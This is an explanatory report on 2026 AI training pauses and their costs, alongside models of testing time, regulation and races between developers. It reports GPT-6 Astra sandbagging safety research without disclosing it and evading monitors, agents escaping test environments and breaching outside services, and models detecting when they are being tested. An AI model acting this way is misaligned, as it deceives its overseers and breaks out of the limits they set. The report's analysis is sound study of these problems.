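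AI can also help fix problems in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each problem came with a measure, so the agents could try many fixes and keep those that worked. AI writes software proofs well for much the same reason.

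AI is much less useful where nobody can score the answer automatically. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would reach 60% about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it. A developer that uses AI to produce thousands of safety ideas will therefore still need experts to choose among them, and experts' time may become the main cost.

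Some checks also get harder as models become more capable. Chan told Axios that models are learning to recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic saw more signs of this in Mythos 5 than in earlier models, and had to run extra experiments to find out whether this had distorted the test results.

A model used for safety checks may also do them badly on purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks described as capabilities research. The model did not tell users its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought the model would often have been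 right to refuse openly.

At those rates, a developer would need 1.6 times as much work from the model to complete the same number of safety items. The developer would also have to check for the problem, and detecting a gap between 10% and 16% by the usual statistical standard takes about 490 items under each description. Someone would have to write these as matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose.

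## OpenAI and Anthropic training delays in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed the training of new models for safety reasons. Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer sets the model tasks, such as fixing a program, and rewards successful attempts. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning partway through, and Anthropic postponed the start of a pretraining run.

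### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could restart.

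On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and had delayed the model's wider release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the July breach.

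OpenAI gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Engineers used the time to isolate the computers that run untrusted code, test their defences by attacking them, and extend their monitoring. Many Astra experiments were still waiting for more secure computers. OpenAI was moving safety research to those computers first, so the stoppage had evidently interrupted some safety work too.

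OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not say how much they cost. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. The company will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Astra was on the market by 11 September, so the August measures probably delayed its release by five weeks at most.

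Despite the August repairs, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again on the weekend of 19–20 September, and the company stopped training a second time (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). This pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening security and cutting off internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The announcement came three weeks after the 11 days ended, so some of the work may have stopped for longer. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage.

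Waymo made a similar mistake when it released a school bus update that did not fix the fault. Five more days of testing in August would have saved OpenAI time on average if they had more than about a 45% chance of preventing the 11-day pause (5 ÷ 11). That chance is hard to estimate because engineers can only test for the escape routes they think of.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic was at first unwilling to slow down. In February it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By September its chief executive was arguing for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), partly because AI had been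 advancing much faster since the summer.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its other research.

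Amodei described the effect of delay in terms of Anthropic's position in the race. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. The staff time is easier to price. A hundred people working for six weeks do about 11.5 person-years of work, which would cost $11.5 million at a hypothetical $1 million per person per year.

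Investors did not seem to expect a serious loss, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. But the rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the delay itself, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and the same essay proposed laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

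Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. During that time, the company can still test the model and use it for safety research.

### Forced and planned delays

An incident forced OpenAI to pause in September, whereas Anthropic chose its delay in advance, and Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted it. The August case falls between these two because the first stoppage came straight after the breach, but OpenAI told reporters that the wider measures were not simply a reaction to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The concern about Astra's abilities supports that account.

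A planned delay should cost less per day, because managers can line up other work for the staff and computers. But it is harder for outsiders to tell whether it is real. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. If so, the true delay is shorter than six weeks. Another reader thought an employee would probably expose a sham. It would also be odd to move 100 people to different jobs just for show.

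### What idle chips cost

Suppose an AI chip costs $35,000 and its owner writes it off evenly over 42 months, or about 1,278 days. The chip loses about $27 of its value each day, whether or not anyone uses it. A company with 100,000 idle chips would lose about $30 million in 11 days.

The table applies this to all three delays, although neither company is known to have left 100,000 chips idle. The last column uses the earlier example of a new model that would earn an extra $5 million a day.

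| Delay | Value lost on 100,000 idle chips | Sales lost if release slips by as long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September (11 days) | $30 million | $55 million |
| OpenAI, August (14 days) | $38 million | $70 million |
| Anthropic, from November (42 days) | $115 million | $210 million |

Adding the two columns would count some of the loss twice, because the chips' value comes mainly from the models they help produce and run.

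A company can reduce the loss on idle chips by giving them other work. OpenAI had plenty of other work for its chips in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI moved 80% of the chips to work worth three-quarters as much as training, the 11-day loss would fall from $30 million to $12 million. Anthropic knew about its delay beforehand, so it could have planned other uses for nearly all the chips.

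Reassigning chips does not recover sales lost to a late release. Those losses can easily exceed the loss on equipment, especially if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime. They can also be close to zero if pausing the training did not delay the release, or if the current model is selling as fast as the company can serve it.

Monitoring could cost OpenAI more than either pause, because it continues after training resumes. If the company monitors work that occupies 20,000 chips, a 20% overhead takes another 4,000. Each chip loses $10,000 in value a year, so the monitoring would cost $40 million a year, more than the 11-day pause would cost with all 100,000 chips idle. North Sea oil companies also spent most of their money on lasting changes to their platforms.

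### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought the group's model slightly underestimated this postponement.

The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research. For six weeks, its researchers can keep using existing models to look for better training methods, and can apply what they find to the January run. But they lose the extra help that the new model would have given them.

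In an invented example, the new model would make research 6% faster. In 42 days, researchers using it would do work that would take 44.5 days with the old model. The 42-day delay therefore leaves them 2.5 days' work behind, which they can make up in about 2.4 days once they have the new model. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would set them back 14 days.

Nobody knows which figure is closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The two-to-three-day estimate also seems to cover only the pretraining delay, and moving 100 people away from capabilities work would add some further delay.

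Even if a delay sets research back only a few days, customers may get the new model six weeks late. Amodei's point about a narrow lead is therefore a stronger claim about sales than about research.

The six-week training delay can still improve safety even if it delays research only briefly. If Anthropic finishes its security work by January, thieves cannot steal the new model while its defences are weak. This benefit depends on finishing the security work before the model is ready, and would be just as large if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as they would have without the delay.

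### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants the law to require a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. This is narrower than annawang's proposal to delay all internal use, because staff could still use the new model for other work.

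The table gives forecasts of how much such waits would delay three milestones. The first two columns of forecasts are from Lifland, and the third is from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

| Length of wait | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
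|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Even the 14-day wait has a larger effect than Anthropic's one-off six-week delay, because it applies to every new model. Researchers always work with a slightly older model, so they take longer to produce the next one, which is then delayed as well. Both sets of forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also says the uncertainty is high.

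The wait is useful because it gives testers time to catch a faulty model before it helps build its successor. A model that does safety work badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did, might do more harm when used inside the company than when sold to customers. Sixty days is also far longer than the few days some outside testers now get. The direct cost is modest, because the company can keep using its chips and the proposed wait would not itself stop it from selling the new model. If the new model makes research 6% faster, losing its help for 60 days sets research back by about 3.4 days.

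A law would also bind competitors. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition in July acknowledging that no company was in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In February, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, which shows how easily a company can abandon a voluntary promise.

Many critics object that the wait is too short. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver should stop. Häggström was criticising the 14-day version, but the forecasts suggest that 60 to 90 days would still be too short to meet his objection. Amodei had hoped in September that a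 slower pace might gain an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. Lifland supports the wait as a first step but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

China is also the main worry for people who think the wait is too long. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up roughly 30% to 80% of an American lead of 6 to 12 months. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as limiting chip exports, and has time for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The reply is reasonable for a single wait of this length, but gets weaker if an agency keeps extending the wait.

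The law would also have to define a model with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that the wait applies to every improvement from January 2027, an assumption Lifland calls generous, so a law with a loophole would probably achieve less than forecast. Inspectors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is hard because some training, like the ranking of ChatGPT's answers, makes a model both safer and more useful.

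A fixed wait also delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, whatever the tests find, and a developer could put a dangerous model to work on its successor after 90 days unless the agency stepped in. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become and show that they have adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. This would tie delays to the level of danger, but someone would have to decide when the safeguards were adequate. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions to be unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. A 60-day wait requires less judgement, and a regulator could start enforcing one much sooner.

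## Models of how long to test before release

Engineers and economists have tried to calculate how long to test each product before release. In 1980 the software researchers Kazu Okumoto and Amrit Goel published a formula for this that others still build on.

### When another week stops paying

Okumoto and Goel assumed that testers find many faults at first and fewer later, because fewer remain. The expected number found by week t is

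a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the total number of faults and b is the rate at which testers find each one. With a = 100 and b = 0.1 a week, testers find about ten faults in the first week and half of all the faults by week 7.

If the developer releases the software in week T, the total cost is

c1 × faults found before release + c2 × faults found after release + c3 × T

Here c1 and c2 are the costs of fixing a fault before and after release, and c3 is the cost of a week of testing. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) note in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* that c3 can include the cost of delay.

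In week T, testers find about ab·e^(−bT) more faults, and finding each one before release saves c2 − c1. The developer should stop when that saving no longer covers the cost of the week:

ab(c2 − c1)e^(−bT) = c3

T = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

Suppose a week of testing costs $1 million and a fault costs an extra $0.5 million to fix after release. The best time to stop is after about 16 weeks, with 20 faults left. If the extra cost is $5 million, the best time is after about 39 weeks, with two faults left. Making faults ten times as expensive to fix after release adds only 23 weeks, because each week of testing finds fewer faults than the one before.

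A high cost of delay can rule out testing. If catching a fault before release saves $0.5 million, the first week of testing saves about $5 million, so under the formula the developer should release immediately if a week's delay costs more than that. The AI model in an earlier example would bring in an extra $5 million a day, or $35 million a week. With the same a and b, its developer should test only if each fault would cost at least $3.5 million more after release than before.

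A developer also has to estimate a and b while testing is still going on. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella tried this on records of 397 faults from a real project, with invented costs, updating the estimates at regular intervals. The formula first recommended release after 30,500 units of testing time, which would have cost 21% more than release at the cheapest time, 79,397 units. Release at 51,000 units would have cost only 0.3% more than the minimum, but they could identify that time only because they had the full record. Their results suggest that a developer should keep testing for a while after the formula first recommends release.

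### Disasters and hidden faults

At both stopping times in the first example, the remaining faults would cost an extra $10 million (20 × $0.5 million or 2 × $5 million). The formula always leaves the same expected loss, c3 ÷ b. That is reasonable for a company with many products and many small faults, because its losses average out.

It is much less reasonable for a single disaster. Suppose the software has one possible fault, which would cause $1 trillion of damage. The formula gives a testing time of 115 weeks, which leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance that the fault is still there. But the developer has never found a fault of this kind, so it can only guess b, the rate at which testers would find one. If the true rate is half the guess, the chance is about 1 in 300 and the expected loss is over $3 billion.

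The formula also assumes that someone can fix the fault after release, at a price. An irreversible disaster cannot be repaired, and people may not agree on what price to assign to it. As the price rises, the recommended testing time increases until it exceeds the product's useful life, which means never releasing the product.

Some faults never show up in tests, so for them b is zero. If five of the 100 faults are like this, about seven remain after 39 weeks instead of two. The test records would look just like those of a program with 95 faults, so the developer would get no warning. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have such a fault. More weeks of the same tests would not find it, so the developer would do better to pay for a different kind of test.

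### Approval thresholds for medicines

Drug regulators must decide how much evidence is enough, knowing that a trial's result may be due to chance. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing. Under a stricter standard, regulators approve fewer useless drugs but also reject more good ones, unless the company recruits more patients.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, set the threshold by weighing these two mistakes against each other. In a simple version of the calculation, the regulator minimises

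expected harm = (1 − p)αA + pβR

where p is the chance that the drug works, α the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting a good one. A is the harm from a wrongful approval, such as side effects with no benefit, and R is the harm from a wrongful rejection, which leaves patients untreated. The researchers used national data on the burden of each disease to compare A with R.

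The table gives the best thresholds for a hypothetical trial, assuming that half of the drugs tested work and that the trial would detect 85% of those at the usual 2.5% threshold.

| Harm from a wrongful rejection | Best threshold (useless drugs approved) | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the harm from a wrongful approval | 1.2% | 23% |
| Equal harm | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Ten times the harm | 23% | 1.2% |

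In this trial, the usual 2.5% is best if a wrongful approval does about four times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

An earlier version of the study, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), put the best threshold at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2%, stricter than the usual standard. The threshold also affects how long testing takes. To keep a 90% chance of approving a good drug, a trial with a 27.9% threshold needs about a third as many patients as one with a 2.5% threshold. A trial with a 1.2% threshold needs about 19% more.

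The looser threshold is easier to defend when most of the drugs tested work. If half of them work and nearly all of those pass, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless at a 27.9% threshold. If only one in five works, more than half of approved drugs would be useless. Patients would then have trouble telling which approved drugs to take, and that harm is hard to include in A.

Unlike the software formula, this method can give more weight to patients who die waiting. But it relies on records of how many people each disease kills, and no such records exist for AI disasters.

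### Waiting for a reviewer

Some of the time before release is spent in a queue. In the simplest model, applications arrive at random, the time each review takes varies at random, and one reviewer takes them in order. If ρ is the reviewer's workload as a share of capacity, a new application finds an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it, including the one under review. Each takes an average of one review time, so

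average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) review times

When a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the wait for a review is 4 times as long as the review itself. At 95%, it is 19 times as long. A reviewer with no spare time can't catch up after a busy month, so the backlog remains.

Cutting applications by 16% would reduce the workload from 95% to 80% and the wait by almost four-fifths. Hiring more reviewers has a similar effect, which helps explain why American drug fees shortened reviews so much. Sharing one queue among ten reviewers also helps, reducing the average wait to about 1.7 review times at 95% workload and 0.2 at 80%, though the wait is still eight times as long at the higher workload. A regulator that keeps its reviewers busy 95% of the time looks efficient in its own accounts, but the losses from waiting fall on applicants.

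The formula no longer applies when workload exceeds 100% of capacity, because the queue keeps growing. England's building regulator seems to have been over capacity in 2026, when its backlog was growing.

### A race between developers

The models so far assume that each developer decides alone, but a developer with rivals also has to worry about who finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

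Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

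Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk x. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1 to give the chance of disaster.

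| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It is also more likely when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

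In this model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. All the danger in the model therefore comes from the race, so the model can't be used to estimate how much of the real danger comes from racing. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond when a rival slows down.

### What the 2026 models add

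*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would still hurt a firm that had dropped out, so the firm may as well try to win.

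*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a two-player race in which both players suffer equally from a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The loss counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it cancels out, and even an enormous risk doesn't slow the race. Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize or making the developer liable for twice each player's loss, although liability depends on the company being able to pay.

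*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result, that a high enough risk makes two firms slow down without any law. In the model, disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, which improves at a steady pace, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer. At low risk both firms race, and at intermediate risk each slows down only if it expects the other to.

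The disagreement is over whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger. Restraint helps if that developer is well ahead, but it hardly helps if an equally capable rival carries on. American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is closer to Tan's assumption.

Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy is safer when teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh find that openness is safer when firms can respond to each other. If firms can hide their internal models for long enough, one can build up a lead before its rival notices, and the restraint breaks down at intermediate risk. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond seems more realistic, because developers release new models several times a year.

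Competition can also make developers wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay release to learn from its rivals' mistakes, as American regulators learned about thalidomide from doctors abroad. If every firm waits for another to release first, users get a useful product late.

Competition may encourage companies to spend on preventing ordinary errors, such as a travel agent's chatbot giving bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that supplies several competing businesses. The businesses tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the AI company may spend too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard raises spending, though a very strict one could drive the AI company out of the market.

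### Acting alone and acting together

Suppose three equally capable developers each have a new model that would earn $5 million a day, $4 million of it from rivals' customers and $1 million from new ones. If all three delayed release by 30 days, each developer's expected disaster losses would fall by $60 million, and each delay would account for a third of that reduction.

| Millions per delaying developer | One delays | All three delay | Two delay, one refuses |
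|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Disaster losses avoided | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Net gain | −130 | 30 | −50 |

A shared rule costs each developer a fifth as much as acting alone, because customers have no newer model to switch to. It also avoids three times as much expected loss. In the last column, the developer that refuses to follow the rule takes half the customers the other two would have won. The rule therefore fails if even one strong rival, perhaps in another country, does not join.

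*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to three labs whose AI increasingly speeds up its own development. In the model, a lab under a common rule will accept a month of delay if it lowers the expected number of catastrophes by at least 0.0025. In a race, the reduction must be at least 0.083, 33 times as much. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, it achieves only 27% of the rule's reduction in risk, because its rivals slow down only a little.

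These figures come from a scenario in which racing leads to catastrophe 75% of the time. When racing leads to catastrophe 25% of the time, the racing lab's requirement is about seven times the common rule's. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research, which makes the speed of the race an assumption of the model rather than a prediction.

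In Gan's model, requiring labs to use more of their computing for safety reduces risk less than also limiting their speed. If every lab has to use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed. Without the speed limit, the racing labs would have no computing left for customers, which no real company could afford. Gan leaves out income from customers, so the model probably overestimates how much labs would offset the safety requirement.

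### When the rule itself cannot work

A common rule also gives each developer a reason to cheat. In the three-developer example, a developer that secretly releases its model while the others wait gains $150 million in sales and loses only $20 million worth of its own protection. Fines or inspections would have to outweigh that $130 million difference. A public release is easy to spot, but secret use of a new model for a developer's own research is much harder to detect.

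Even perfect compliance with a common rule may not prevent catastrophe. Under Gan's rule, the labs almost stop capability research and take 69 months to make the progress they would make in 18 months of racing. If the rule allows only 12 months of delay, for fear of an outside rival, it can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% at best.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the paper's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. That takes at least 17.2 months if a lab devotes all its computing to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, including the 18 that development takes at full speed.

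The lab can do the safety work first and still finish on time because its computing power doubles every six months. If it starts capability research a year late, an eighth of its computing power can do the work that half would have done at the start, which leaves the rest for customers or more safety research. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

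The result depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Keeping the promises on both risk and delay requires safety research at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is half as productive, no division of the lab's computing would keep both, and the regulator would have to accept more risk or a longer delay.
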